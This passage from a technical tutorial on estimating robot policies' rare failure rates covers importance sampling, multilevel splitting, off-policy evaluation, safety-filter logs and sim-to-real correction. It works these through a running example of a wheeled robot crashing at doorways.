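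A third test compared 50 checkpoints of the humanoid policy to find the most reliable one. With plain sampling, 36 of the 50 had no failures by the end, which left no basis for choosing among them. The weighted method soon found failures in the weak checkpoints and selected a policy more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with plain sampling. Reliability went up and down during training, so taking the last checkpoint would not have solved the problem.

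### If the weaker versions fail differently

The method assumes that earlier checkpoints fail in ways related to the final policy's failures, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient if the failures are unrelated. Training can remove one kind of failure and introduce another. For example, a robot that has learned to drive faster may stop getting stuck at door frames but start skidding in open rooms, where the slower, earlier checkpoints were safe.

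Suppose the predictor is right about doorways but puts the risk in open rooms at 1 in 10 million when it is really 1 in 1,000. Under the square-root rule, 1,000 accepted episodes would include about 981 doorways and only 19 open rooms, each with a weight of about 51. In 98% of such collections, no open-room crash occurs and the estimate is about 0.5%. In the other 2%, a single crash raises the estimate by five percentage points, to about 5.6%. The average over many collections is still exactly 0.595%, but a team that runs only one will almost always get a figure that is too low.

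Two features of the humanoid study reduce this danger. Its predictor was trained on weaker policies, and such predictors tend to overestimate risk and so accept more situations. It also compared each new pose with the 32 most similar ones in its training data and gave a higher risk if none of them was close. The paper further recommends running plain episodes alongside the weighted ones and using the plain estimate if the plain episodes contain several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes. But choosing between two estimates after seeing the results introduces some bias, so it is better to build the plain episodes into the proposal.

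### A guaranteed share of ordinary episodes

A mixture proposal does this. If $s(x)$ is the distribution aimed at failures, the engineers draw from

$$q(x) = (1-\lambda)\,s(x) + \lambda\,\rho(x), \qquad w(x) \le \frac{1}{\lambda},$$

so a share $\lambda$ of the episodes comes from the ordinary distribution. The weight can't exceed $1/\lambda$ because $q(x)$ is at least $\lambda\rho(x)$ everywhere. The robot's half-and-half design is an example: it amounts to 47% doorway-only episodes and 53% ordinary ones, and $1/0.526$ gives the largest weight, 1.9.

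*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses mixtures both to collect training data and to measure failure rates. Its criticality world model is a small network that predicts the risk of failure without simulating the outcome. For the Go2, a four-legged robot, the network scores 10,000 possible bumps and hollows in the ground ahead. When the highest score passes a threshold, the simulator draws terrain in proportion to the scores 99% of the time and uniformly 1% of the time. The network was trained on data with most of the safe steps removed, so its scores aren't probabilities. The failure-rate estimate is still valid, because the weights depend only on how often the simulator draws each piece of terrain.

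The original Go2 policy had an estimated failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000, so 120,000 plain episodes would contain about 43 failures. In a comparison with an improved version, 120,000 biased episodes contained at least 681 failures of the original policy, or about 57 in 10,000. Averaging these episodes without weights would give at least about 16 times the estimated rate. The weighted figure applies only to a uniform mix of the 10,000 terrain patches, which may differ from the ground at any real site.

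Training on more kinds of failure can also make a predictor less accurate on ordinary cases. He and colleagues trained a small classifier on two sets of data, each with 100 ordinary examples and 10 exceptional ones. When the exceptional examples came from ten different regions and the ordinary ones from a single region, the classifier was 77% accurate on nine of the exceptional regions and 71% accurate on ordinary cases. With ten ordinary regions and one exceptional region, accuracy was 45% on the exceptional regions and 92% on ordinary cases. A failure predictor can face the same trade-off, because with a fixed budget, collecting more kinds of crash may mean collecting fewer kinds of the safe driving it also has to recognise. Weighting or resampling the log afterwards changes how much each example counts, but it can't add situations that are missing from the log.

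### Confidence bounds for weighted data

The Clopper–Pearson bound for plain episodes doesn't apply here, since a weighted crash no longer counts as exactly 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement that uses the cap on the weights. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W_{\max},$$

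where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes $w(x_i)C_i$ and $W_{\max} = 1/\lambda$. The formula is an empirical Bernstein bound, which means that it becomes tighter when the outcomes vary less.

They use it to check sets of starting states classified as safe using a simplified model. In one test, the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared in the simplified model but at only 3 in the simulator. About 0.85% of the supposedly safe states led to a collision, all in a narrow strip at the edge of the set. A learned classifier located the strip, and the mixture then drew extra samples from it. With $N$ samples, the gap between the upper bound and the true rate shrank almost in proportion to $1/N$, compared with roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ for plain sampling.

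That faster rate can't continue indefinitely. Some of the mixture's episodes come from the ordinary distribution, and most of those end safely, so the weighted outcomes keep varying even if the classifier is perfect. With enough episodes, the square-root term dominates.

The gain was smaller for a simulated quadrotor that had to stay between two heights. Dietrich and colleagues drew 85% of the samples from the ordinary distribution because the learned failure region missed some of the failures. With a million samples and a permitted error of one in a million, the bound was 1.38%. Plain sampling gave a bound of 1.43%, and the true rate was about 1.37%.

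Importance sampling gives the wheeled robot a looser guaranteed bound. At 95% confidence, the Bernstein bound from 10,000 half-and-half episodes is 0.89%, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound from 60 crashes in 10,000 plain episodes is 0.74%. The importance-sampling estimate is more precise, but the Bernstein bound is much more cautious. At this confidence level, importance sampling has to cut the variance by a factor of more than 2.7 before the Bernstein bound can be tighter, however many episodes the engineers run. Plain episodes are therefore the simpler choice for an acceptance test of a robot that crashes in 0.6% of rooms. The weighted design is still useful because it gives a more precise estimate and produces more crashes, and its advantage can be far greater when failures are as rare as the humanoid's.

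### Weights that multiply over an episode

So far, most of the weights have concerned the start of the episode. Engineers can also bias what happens later, such as gusts, sensor errors or the braking of other cars. The weight of the episode is then a product with one factor per step:

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\rho(u_t \mid \text{history})}{q(u_t \mid \text{history})},$$

where $u_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$. The policy keeps choosing its own actions, so the data remain on-policy. (Weights for a changed policy come up in the next section.)

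Such products can become useless quickly. Suppose one of the robot's wheels slips with a probability of 1% at each step, and the engineers raise this to 10% for all 200 steps. A typical episode then has 20 slips and 180 steps without one, and its weight is

$$0.1^{20} \times 1.1^{180} \approx 3 \times 10^{-13}.$$

The average weight must still be 1, so a tiny number of episodes with very few slips would have to account for almost all of the total weight. A sample of 10,000 episodes is unlikely to include any of them. This problem is called weight collapse, or degeneracy, and it means the engineers can learn almost nothing about the crash rate from the log, even though it contains many crashes.

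The standard measure of the problem is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $N$ when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Raising the slip probability from 1% to 2% over 200 steps leaves an effective sample size of about 36% of $N$. A tenfold increase limited to the 20 steps before a doorway leaves about 18%, while the same increase over all 200 steps leaves a theoretical share of about 3 in 100 million. It is therefore better to bias only the few steps at which a disturbance is likely to matter.

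He and colleagues use a similar method. Their simulator uses biased draws only when the predicted risk is high, and it tracks the running product. In their simulated robot-arm tasks, it returns to ordinary draws for the rest of the episode once the product falls below 0.01. This stops the product from falling further but sets no upper limit on it.

Weights applied at the start of an episode can also make estimates imprecise when the sample is small. In the same group's test of a real robot arm putting a banana on a plate, the 50 weighted trials had an effective sample size of only 12.4, and the 95% interval for the original policy's failure rate ran from 6% to 17%. The group drew one tenth of the training scenes uniformly. With that share, a single failed trial could have a weight of up to 10 and add up to 20 percentage points to an estimate from 50 trials.

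### Splitting an episode into stages

Multilevel splitting avoids weights by running the simulator unchanged and copying the runs that come close to failure. It requires a sequence of stages leading to a crash, and the simulator's full state must be saved so that runs can restart from it.

For the wheeled robot, a splitting run could begin with 1,000 ordinary episodes. About 50 reach a doorway. The engineers save those states, start 1,000 new runs from them with fresh random numbers, and find that about 200 go off centre. Another 1,000 runs from the off-centre states produce about 500 crashes. The estimate is the product of the three shares:

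$$\hat p = 0.05 \times 0.20 \times 0.50 = 0.5\%.$$

If all states at a given stage were equally risky, the relative variance would be about

$$\sum_j \frac{1-p_j}{n\,p_j},$$

where $p_j$ is the share that gets through stage $j$ and $n$ the number of runs per stage. This gives a relative error of 15%, compared with 26% for 3,000 plain episodes, and the later runs are shorter. The benefit grows as failures become rarer. Six stages with a 10% chance each lead to a failure probability of one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative error is about 23%, for which plain sampling would need more than 18 million episodes.

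The formula underestimates the error, because the states are seldom equally risky and many of the final runs share an ancestor. The 500 crashes all descend from about 50 doorways, and a single unusually narrow doorway may account for a large share of them. Repeating the entire procedure several times and comparing the results gives a more realistic estimate of the error. Splitting also needs some randomness after the restart.

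The calculation also gives 0.5% instead of 0.595%. Robots that crash in open rooms never pass the first stage, so a script that follows only the doorway runs misses 16% of the failure probability, just as the doorway-only design does. Distance to the nearest obstacle is a better measure of progress, because a robot has to get close to an obstacle before hitting it. But a crash that develops within one step can still skip all the stages.

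The cross-entropy method also approaches failure through intermediate levels. It draws samples, gives more weight to those closest to failure, fits a new proposal to them, and repeats this until the proposal covers the failures themselves. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) explains that the method converges slowly on very rare failures when the proposal's tails are thin, and that the weights can degenerate when there are several separate failure regions, especially if their number isn't known in advance. The paper's version starts with many components, removes unneeded ones, and adds a heavy-tailed component whose share shrinks as the search proceeds. The paper reports more accurate and stable estimates than with the earlier method.

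Both splitting and the cross-entropy method need a continuous measure of how close an episode came to failing. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the policy failed, so they rejected these methods and used weaker checkpoints instead.

### Checking the weights, and failures that the checks miss

Engineers should check the weights before trusting a weighted estimate. The weights should average close to 1, the effective sample size should not be a tiny fraction of the number of episodes, and no single crash should supply a large part of the estimate. In the half-and-half design, an open-room crash has a weight of 1.9 out of an expected total of 59.5 for all crashes, or about 3%. If one crash supplied a third, the estimate would depend largely on chance, and its calculated standard error would also be unreliable.

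The effective sample size is easy to misread because it depends only on the weights, not on where the crashes happen. It is about 5,500 for the 10,000 half-and-half episodes, even though they estimate the crash rate as precisely as 26,000 plain ones would. The doorway-only design has the maximum effective sample size of 10,000 because all its weights are equal, but its estimate is wrong.

The average weight would reveal this mistake, because it would be 0.05 instead of 1. But software often rescales the weights to average 1, which hides the mistake and changes the estimate to 10%. The check can also miss the omission of rarer rooms. Suppose half of the open-room crashes happen in the 1% of rooms that have a glass wall, and the proposal never draws such a room. The average weight drops to 0.99, with a standard error of 0.009, so the drop could easily be chance, even though the estimate loses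 8% of the failure probability.

Including some plain episodes gives some protection against missed regions, provided that the engineers look at where the crashes in those episodes occur. Suppose they run 2,000 plain episodes alongside a doorway-only batch. Comparing the two crash rates is very unlikely to reveal a missed region, since the plain episodes should contain about 12 crashes and the doorway estimate predicts 10. But there is an 85% chance that at least one of the plain crashes happens in an open room, which would show that the doorway-only batch missed a region where crashes occur.

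This check can miss rare failure regions. If a region causes a crash in a fraction $r$ of plain episodes, the probability that it goes unnoticed in $m$ of them is about $e^{-rm}$. For a region responsible for one crash in 10,000 episodes, 2,000 plain episodes miss it 82% of the time. If those 2,000 episodes contain no crash outside the known regions, the 95% upper bound on the combined crash rate from all missed regions is about $3/m$, or 0.15%, which is a quarter of the robot's total crash rate.

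None of these checks can reveal a wrong scenario distribution either, such as one with too few doorways.

### When collecting failures is itself dangerous

All these methods produce extra crashes, which do little harm in a simulator. On a real robot, or with real customers, data collection has to limit the number of bad outcomes. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) studies how to evaluate a new policy as accurately as possible under such a limit. It assumes that an existing baseline policy is acceptably safe. The data-collecting policies may choose different actions from the policy under evaluation, but their total safety score has to stay above a fixed percentage of what the baseline would have achieved.

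Without that limit, the best way to collect data is to try each action in proportion to the product of how often the new policy would choose it and how variable its results are. SaVeR estimates this variability as it collects data and keeps a safety budget. When the budget is positive, it collects informative data, starting with a period of general exploration, and when the budget is negative, it runs the baseline until the budget recovers. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SaVeR's error approaches that of an ideal safe method given the variability in advance.

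They also show that some problems have no good solution. In their example, two actions are safe and give nearly constant rewards, while a third is unsafe and gives highly variable ones. If the new policy chooses all three equally often, the most accurate evaluation would spend 89% of its trials on the unsafe action, but a permitted safety loss of 20% relative to the baseline allows at most 43%. Estimating a crash rate on real hardware is a severe case of the same problem, because the most informative runs are the most likely to end in a crash.

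SaVeR's setting is still much simpler than that of the robots in this field. The analysis requires a finite number of states and actions and known transition probabilities, and it estimates an average reward, which is easier to measure than a rare failure. SaVeR's limit applies to the expected total over the whole collection, so a single episode can still go badly wrong. For the wheeled robot, it is safer to collect the extra crashes in simulation and use the real robot for fewer, ordinary runs.

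## Reusing the data after the policy, its safety filter or the simulator changes

The wheeled robot's 10,000 episodes come from one checkpoint driving without a safety filter in one simulator. Engineers will eventually retrain the policy, add a filter that stops the robot in dangerous moments, and move it into a real building. Collecting all the data again after each change is expensive, especially on hardware, but the old episodes may no longer represent the system they want to assess.

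### A retrained policy

Suppose the retrained robot lines up with doorways earlier, so it goes off centre in 20 of 500 doorway episodes instead of 100. If off-centre approaches are as dangerous as before, they now cause 10 crashes instead of 50. To line up, however, the robot drives close along the wall beside the opening, where the old checkpoint never went. The old log holds 2,000 steps from off-centre approaches but none from beside the wall, so we can't tell from it whether the robot now scrapes the wall.

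In a simulator, the best response is to run the new checkpoint for another 10,000 episodes. Reusing the same rooms makes the comparison between the two checkpoints more precise. If the old checkpoint crashes in 60 rooms and the new one in 45, including 35 where both crash, the difference of 15 crashes depends only on the 25 rooms where just the old checkpoint crashed and the 10 where just the new one did. The standard error of that difference is 5.9 crashes, compared with 10.2 for two separate sets of rooms. If engineers have used these rooms to choose between checkpoints, they still need new rooms to estimate the final crash rate.

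### Off-policy evaluation and long episodes

On a real robot, new runs may be too slow or too dangerous. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would perform from episodes recorded under a different one. The classic method gives each episode an importance weight. Both policies face the same starting situations and the same physics, so these probabilities cancel, leaving only the action probabilities:

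$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}, \qquad \hat p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i\, C_i.$$

The estimate is unbiased if the old policy has some chance of taking any action the new one might take. But small differences between the policies multiply over a long episode. If the new policy is 5% more likely to take each of 200 logged actions, the episode's weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. One crash with this weight among 10,000 episodes would give an estimated crash rate of about 170%.

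Usually some ratios are above 1 and others below, so the loss of precision depends on how much they vary. Suppose the old policy chooses between two steering commands with equal probability at every step, while the new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. Each ratio is 1.2 or 0.8, and its average square is 1.04, so the average squared weight after $T$ steps is $1.04^T$. The table shows the effect on 60 logged crashes, assuming the change in steering doesn't affect the risk.

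| Step at which the crashes happen | Average squared weight | Ordinary crashes that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 100 | 51 | 1 |
| 200 | 2,550 | 0.02 |

The wheeled robot crashes around step 50, so its old log would still give a rough estimate. An old log from a robot that crashes near the end of its episodes would be useless.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name. Two common variants of the method don't reliably solve it. One multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, and the other divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that even with these variants, the amount of data needed in the worst case doubles with each added step. Over 200 steps, it grows by a factor of about 10^60. *Understanding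 the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that weighting step by step isn't guaranteed to reduce the variance in episodes of limited length. For the wheeled robot, weighting step by step makes no difference, because a crash is always the last step and so is multiplied by every ratio in the episode.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* replaces the product with a single ratio, which compares how often the two policies visit each state. The new checkpoint visits off-centre positions a fifth as often as the old one, so each of the 50 crashes there counts as 0.2, however many steps came before it. These ratios are hard to estimate from the old log alone. *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies* (Lee, Guntara and colleagues, 2024) reports that many methods of this kind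 are unstable to train. No ratio can correct for positions beside the wall, because the old log doesn't contain any.

### Deterministic policies

Importance weights can fail after a single step if the new policy is deterministic. If the policy always steers at exactly 3.2 degrees in a certain state, it gives every other angle a probability of zero. A log of continuous steering angles will almost never contain exactly 3.2, so all the weights are zero and the estimated crash rate is also zero.

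One solution is to count logged actions that are close to the new policy's choice. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (2020) traces this to earlier work by Kallus and Zhou on single decisions. Lee and colleagues extend it to longer tasks by placing a bell curve of width $h$ around the new policy's action. They use only one ratio at a time, to train a value function, which avoids the long product. For the updates that train this function,

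$$\text{bias} \propto h^2, \qquad \text{variance} \propto \frac{1}{n h^d},$$

where $n$ is the number of logged steps and $d$ the number of action dimensions. Halving the width cuts the bias to a quarter. It also doubles the variance for a single steering angle and multiplies it by 128 for an arm with seven joints.

The bias is larger where the value changes sharply with the action. Beside a door frame, for example, one degree of steering can decide whether the robot crashes. The method also requires the old policy to have varied its actions, so it can't help if both policies are deterministic.

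### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation needs neither importance weights nor the old policy's action probabilities. It trains a network $\hat Q(o,a)$ to estimate the chance of a crash if the robot takes action $a$ and the new policy drives from then on. For each logged step, the program looks up the next observation, computes what the new policy would do there, and uses the network's current estimate for that action as the training target:

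$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the step ends in a collision,} \\ 0 & \text{if the episode ends safely,} \\ \hat Q\big(o_{t+1},\, \pi_{\text{new}}(o_{t+1})\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Repeated training passes the risk of a crash back from each step to the one before. The average of $\hat Q$ over the starting observations then gives the crash rate.

In *RoboFQE*, Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) applied this method to robot arms that work from camera images, with success rather than a crash as the outcome. For each group of ten simulated tasks, the log held 500 human demonstrations and 250 runs of partly trained policies. On the longest tasks, of up to 520 steps, the estimated return was off by 5.63%. Estimates from three video world models, which generate the policy's future frame by frame, were off by 54% to 69%. The evaluated policies had learned from the benchmark's demonstrations,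 so the log probably covered much of what they did.

In a test on a real robot arm, the log contained no data from the three policies under evaluation. The average error was 7.5%, compared with 10.3% for the best world model, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

These errors are small enough for choosing between policies but too large for measuring rare failures. For a robot that succeeds in 99.4% of episodes, an error of 5.63% in the success rate would be 5.6 percentage points, more than nine times its 0.6% failure rate. Deng and colleagues also tested a policy on chains of five tasks. It completed the whole chain in 76% of runs, but the method estimated 54%, which makes the estimated failure rate 46%, almost double the actual 24%. They attribute the growing error to the log, which has fewer examples of the situations in which later tasks begin.

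Mishandling unfinished episodes can add another error. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) points out that logs often don't distinguish failures from episodes cut off by a time limit, which makes policies look worse than they are. When the outcome is a collision, treating cut-off episodes as safe makes a policy look safer than it is.

Coverage is the main limit of all these methods. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that off-policy evaluation can help select policies but can't validate behaviour that the log doesn't support. For the wheeled robot, $\hat Q$ beside the wall would be a guess. Engineers can roughly check coverage by running the new checkpoint for a few hundred episodes and counting the steps that have no similar step in the old log.

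The guess is especially unreliable if the new policy was itself trained on the old log. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler explain in *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that training against a learned model can favour actions whose outcomes the model wrongly predicts to be good. The policy then performs well in the model but poorly in reality. To counter this, they penalise states and actions that are unlikely in the log, which keeps the policy where the model is more accurate.

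### Logs from several checkpoints

A team that has trained a policy for months usually has logs from many checkpoints. Pooling these logs helps if together they cover what the new policy does, but adding a log can make the estimate worse.

*Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) shows that discarding old data can reduce the variance of an estimate for a new policy. Its example has a single decision and two old policies, one similar to the new policy and one very different. With one sample from each and ordinary importance weights, the variance is 64.27. Dropping the sample from the very different policy reduces it to 4.27.

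They propose dividing by the average of the old policies' action probabilities instead of the probability under the policy that took the action. If each old policy covers the new one, this balanced estimator never has a higher variance than the ordinary one. In their example, its variance is about 12.4, well below 64.27 but still higher than the variance from dropping the poor sample. Weighting each log in inverse proportion to its variance would give 4.20. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (Kallus, Saito and Uehara, 2020) derives the estimator with the lowest variance in every case, but it needs good estimates of $Q$.

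For whole episodes, the balanced weight becomes

$$W = \frac{\prod_t \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid o_t)}{\sum_j \alpha_j \prod_t \pi_j(a_t \mid o_t)},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of episodes from checkpoint $j$. If a tenth of the pooled episodes come from the new checkpoint itself, no weight can exceed 10. This makes it worthwhile to add even a small number of new runs. If the checkpoints are deterministic and act differently, though, the old episodes get a weight of zero and the estimate depends on the new ones alone.

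Pooling episodes from different checkpoints without weighting them is misleading. If three checkpoints crash in 5%, 2% and 0.6% of equally many episodes, the pooled rate is 2.5%, which is not the crash rate of any of them. Failure predictors trained on pooled data have the same problem. If an early checkpoint crashed in 450 of 500 off-centre approaches and the final one in 50 of 100, a predictor trained on both learns a risk of 83%, although the final checkpoint's risk is 50%.

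Such a predictor can still help find dangerous situations, as in Uesato and colleagues' work, but engineers who need probabilities should recalibrate it on episodes from the final checkpoint.

### Episodes stopped by a safety filter

Suppose engineers keep the original policy but add a filter that ends the episode by braking whenever it predicts a crash. In 10,000 episodes, the filter stops 50 of the 60 that would have crashed and 200 that would have been harmless. The log contains 10 crashes and 250 stops, with no record of what would have happened without each stop.

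The crash rate of 0.1% is correct for the robot with its filter but not for the policy alone, which matters if the engineers later change the filter or one of the filter's sensors fails. A report should also mention that the filter stopped 2.5% of the episodes.

| Treatment of the 250 stops | Calculation | Estimated crash rate of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Call them safe | 10 / 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Drop the stopped episodes | 10 / 9,750 | 0.1% |
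| Call them crashes | 260 / 10,000 | 2.6% |
| Continue each run without the filter | 60 / 10,000 | 0.6% |

The log alone shows only that the policy's rate is between 0.1% and 2.6%. Survival analysis can't narrow this range, because the filter is designed to stop the most dangerous runs.

Training a failure predictor on this log is more dangerous. If the engineers label the stops as safe, the predictor will assign almost no risk to the states in which the filter stopped the robot, although the policy would have crashed in 20% of them. If they then use this predictor as the next filter, the robot will drive on in those states, and the crash rate will rise back towards 0.6%.

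In simulation, the engineers can find out what would have happened without the filter by restoring the state saved when it first intervened, including the policy's memory, and running the policy to the end with the filter off. The policy had chosen every action up to that point, so the two parts make an ordinary unfiltered episode. About 50 of the 250 continuations should end in a crash. With one continuation per stop, the Clopper–Pearson bound applies as usual. The continuations take at most 50,000 steps, about 2.5% of the original log.

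Running several continuations from each stop can make the estimate more precise. If every stop has the same 20% risk, many continuations reduce the relative error from 13% to about 7.5%. If the outcome is already settled at the stop, extra continuations don't improve precision. The Clopper–Pearson bound no longer applies to these averages.

Some filters steer around the danger and then return control to the policy. Everything after the first intervention then depends on both the filter and the policy, so the continuation has to start there. Running the continuation once with the filter's action and once with the policy's action also shows whether the intervention reduced the risk.

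An unfiltered log is easier to reuse. Engineers can use it to test any new filter that only stops the robot, because the robot would have driven exactly as logged until the first alarm. If braking takes five steps, an alarm at least five steps before the collision would have prevented it. The engineers can compare many alarm thresholds this way, as long as they test the chosen one on separate episodes. They can't do this for a filter that steers, since the log doesn't show where the filter's actions would have led.

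Engineers cannot restore a real robot to the exact state it was in before. Where a collision would do little harm, such as at low speed against a padded door frame, they could set the filter to ignore a random tenth of its alarms and count each crash that follows an ignored alarm as ten. With 250 alarms, they would see about five such crashes and estimate that ignoring every alarm would have led to 50, with a standard error of about 22.

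### Learning from interventions

It is also unclear how to label runs interrupted by a human takeover. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, label the states just before a person takes control as failures, so their monitor for robot arms can learn without any actual failures. The monitor generates 200 possible futures with a learned model, each ten steps long, and classifies the states in them as failing, normal or under human control. It signals that supervision is needed if at least five of the last ten states look like failures or if the situation is unfamiliar.

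After each round, Liu and colleagues retrain the system on all the data collected so far. In the third round of a task with real coffee pods, the robot and its human helper succeeded in 92.5% of runs, compared with 57.5% for an earlier method. These figures include human help, so they don't measure the policy's own success rate.

For the wheeled robot, this rule would label all 250 stops as failures, although only 50 would have led to a crash. That may be acceptable for an alarm, but it overstates the risk at those moments by a factor of five. The monitor can also miss dangers permanently, because after the first round people watch only when it alerts them. A danger it doesn't detect produces no takeover and no new label.

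Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, collect unsafe examples by simulating ahead while the safety filter is in use. A control barrier function is positive in safe states, and the filter changes actions as little as possible to keep the function's value from falling too fast. They start with an overly cautious function, for example one that limits speed to 2 when the true limit is 3. At regular intervals, the program simulates the filtered controller from the current state. If the simulation becomes unsafe, the program stores the unsafe states as training data and switches to a slower, more careful planner. Near the limit, it also simulates the controller without the filter.

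This method resembles continuing a stopped run with the filter off, because the labels come from what would have happened without the filter. But it needs an accurate model of the system, and Dai and colleagues tested it only on two small simulated systems, a point moving along a line and a ball on a beam. For a robot with a full simulator, continuing from saved states is better. Human takeovers are most useful where no good model exists, but the resulting scores should be used to trigger alarms, not as crash probabilities.

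### From simulation to the real robot

The physics and sensor readings in a real building differ from those in the simulator, and the simulated log can't show by how much. Importance weights can't correct for the difference, because nobody knows the real transition probabilities. Some runs in the real building are therefore necessary.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few real runs with many simulated ones. They test $n$ situations both in reality, with results $Y_i$, and in simulation, with results $f_i$. They then simulate another $N$ situations. In its simplest form, the estimate is

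$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

The second term corrects the simulator's average error. If the simulated success rate is 80% and the real robot's success rate is 10 percentage points lower than the simulator's in the paired runs, the estimate is 70%. The method's confidence intervals are valid for any number of runs, provided that all the situations come from the same distribution.

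Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photo. They scored each run from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (full success). To get more reliable predictions, they simulated each real starting position 20 times with small shifts and averaged the scores.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
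|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Trained on seven objects, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Trained on seven objects, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

Each test used 60 pairs. For the policy trained on one object, adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the average 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulation helps only up to a point, because the 60 pairs limit how precisely researchers can estimate the simulator's error. The additional simulated objects came from a different collection, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real ones, so the guarantee depends on how closely the filtered objects match them.

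The savings would be much smaller for rare crashes. The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N},$$

so simulation helps only if $Y-f$ varies less than $Y$ itself. With one simulated run per room and equally variable results, this requires a correlation above 0.5. But two runs of the wheeled robot in the same room have a correlation of only 0.079, so even a perfect simulator would fall far short. Averaging many simulated runs per room would help, but it could save at most 8% of the real trials, because chance still largely decides whether a given run crashes.

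Small real samples are also unlikely to contain a crash. If the real crash rate is still 0.595%, 60 real runs have a 70% chance of containing none. The 95% upper bound on the crash rate after 60 runs without a crash is 4.9%, which is far too high to confirm the simulated rate.

The method can also be useful after a simulator upgrade, with the new version in place of reality. Badithela and colleagues tried this with two simulators that differed in lighting. The two simulators' scores had a correlation of about 0.97, and the intervals were narrower than those from the paired runs alone. The robot's crashes in the old and new versions could be similarly correlated if both versions use the same rooms and random numbers and the physics has hardly changed.

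### Predicting driving performance from recorded data

Offline driving metrics avoid new runs entirely by comparing a model's planned actions with a human's recorded ones. The best one in Aich and colleagues' comparison of 82 models, which reached a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, was their uncertainty-weighted error:

$$\text{UWE} = \sum_k \beta_k\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\gamma}\, L_k(o_i, a_i),$$

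where $L_k$ is an ordinary error measure, such as the average difference in steering, and $\beta_k$ and $\gamma$ set the weights. To find the uncertainty $u_i$, they run the model several times on the same observation with random parts of the network switched off, then measure how much its answers vary. Using several separately trained models instead raised the correlation to 0.80. Even that leaves 36% of the variation in driving scores unexplained.

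The 82 models also varied more than the candidates in a typical safety decision. They included different networks, checkpoints from different stages of training, and versions with 10% to 30% of the network switched off during the test. A wide range of quality tends to raise correlations, so the metric would probably be less reliable when comparing two good checkpoints.

Aich and colleagues also tested small vehicles in the real world. The uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with every driving measure in short, controlled scenarios with traffic lights and crossing toys. But the plain action error predicted the driving score better on longer outdoor routes.

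### Reuse, reweight or collect again

The right choice depends on which part of the system has changed.

| Change | Reuse | Reweight | Collect again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | The rooms, and old crashes as a guide to dangerous situations | Only if episodes are short, the old policy varied its actions and their probabilities are known | New episodes for the crash rate and for calibrating the predictor |
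| New safety filter | Unfiltered episodes, if the filter only stops the robot | Only if the filter ignores some alarms at random | Continuations from saved states to measure the policy, and full episodes to measure a filter that steers |
| New simulator or real building | Simulated results as predictions | Don't reweight; correct the average with paired runs, if real and simulated results agree closely enough | Real runs, especially if crashes are rare |
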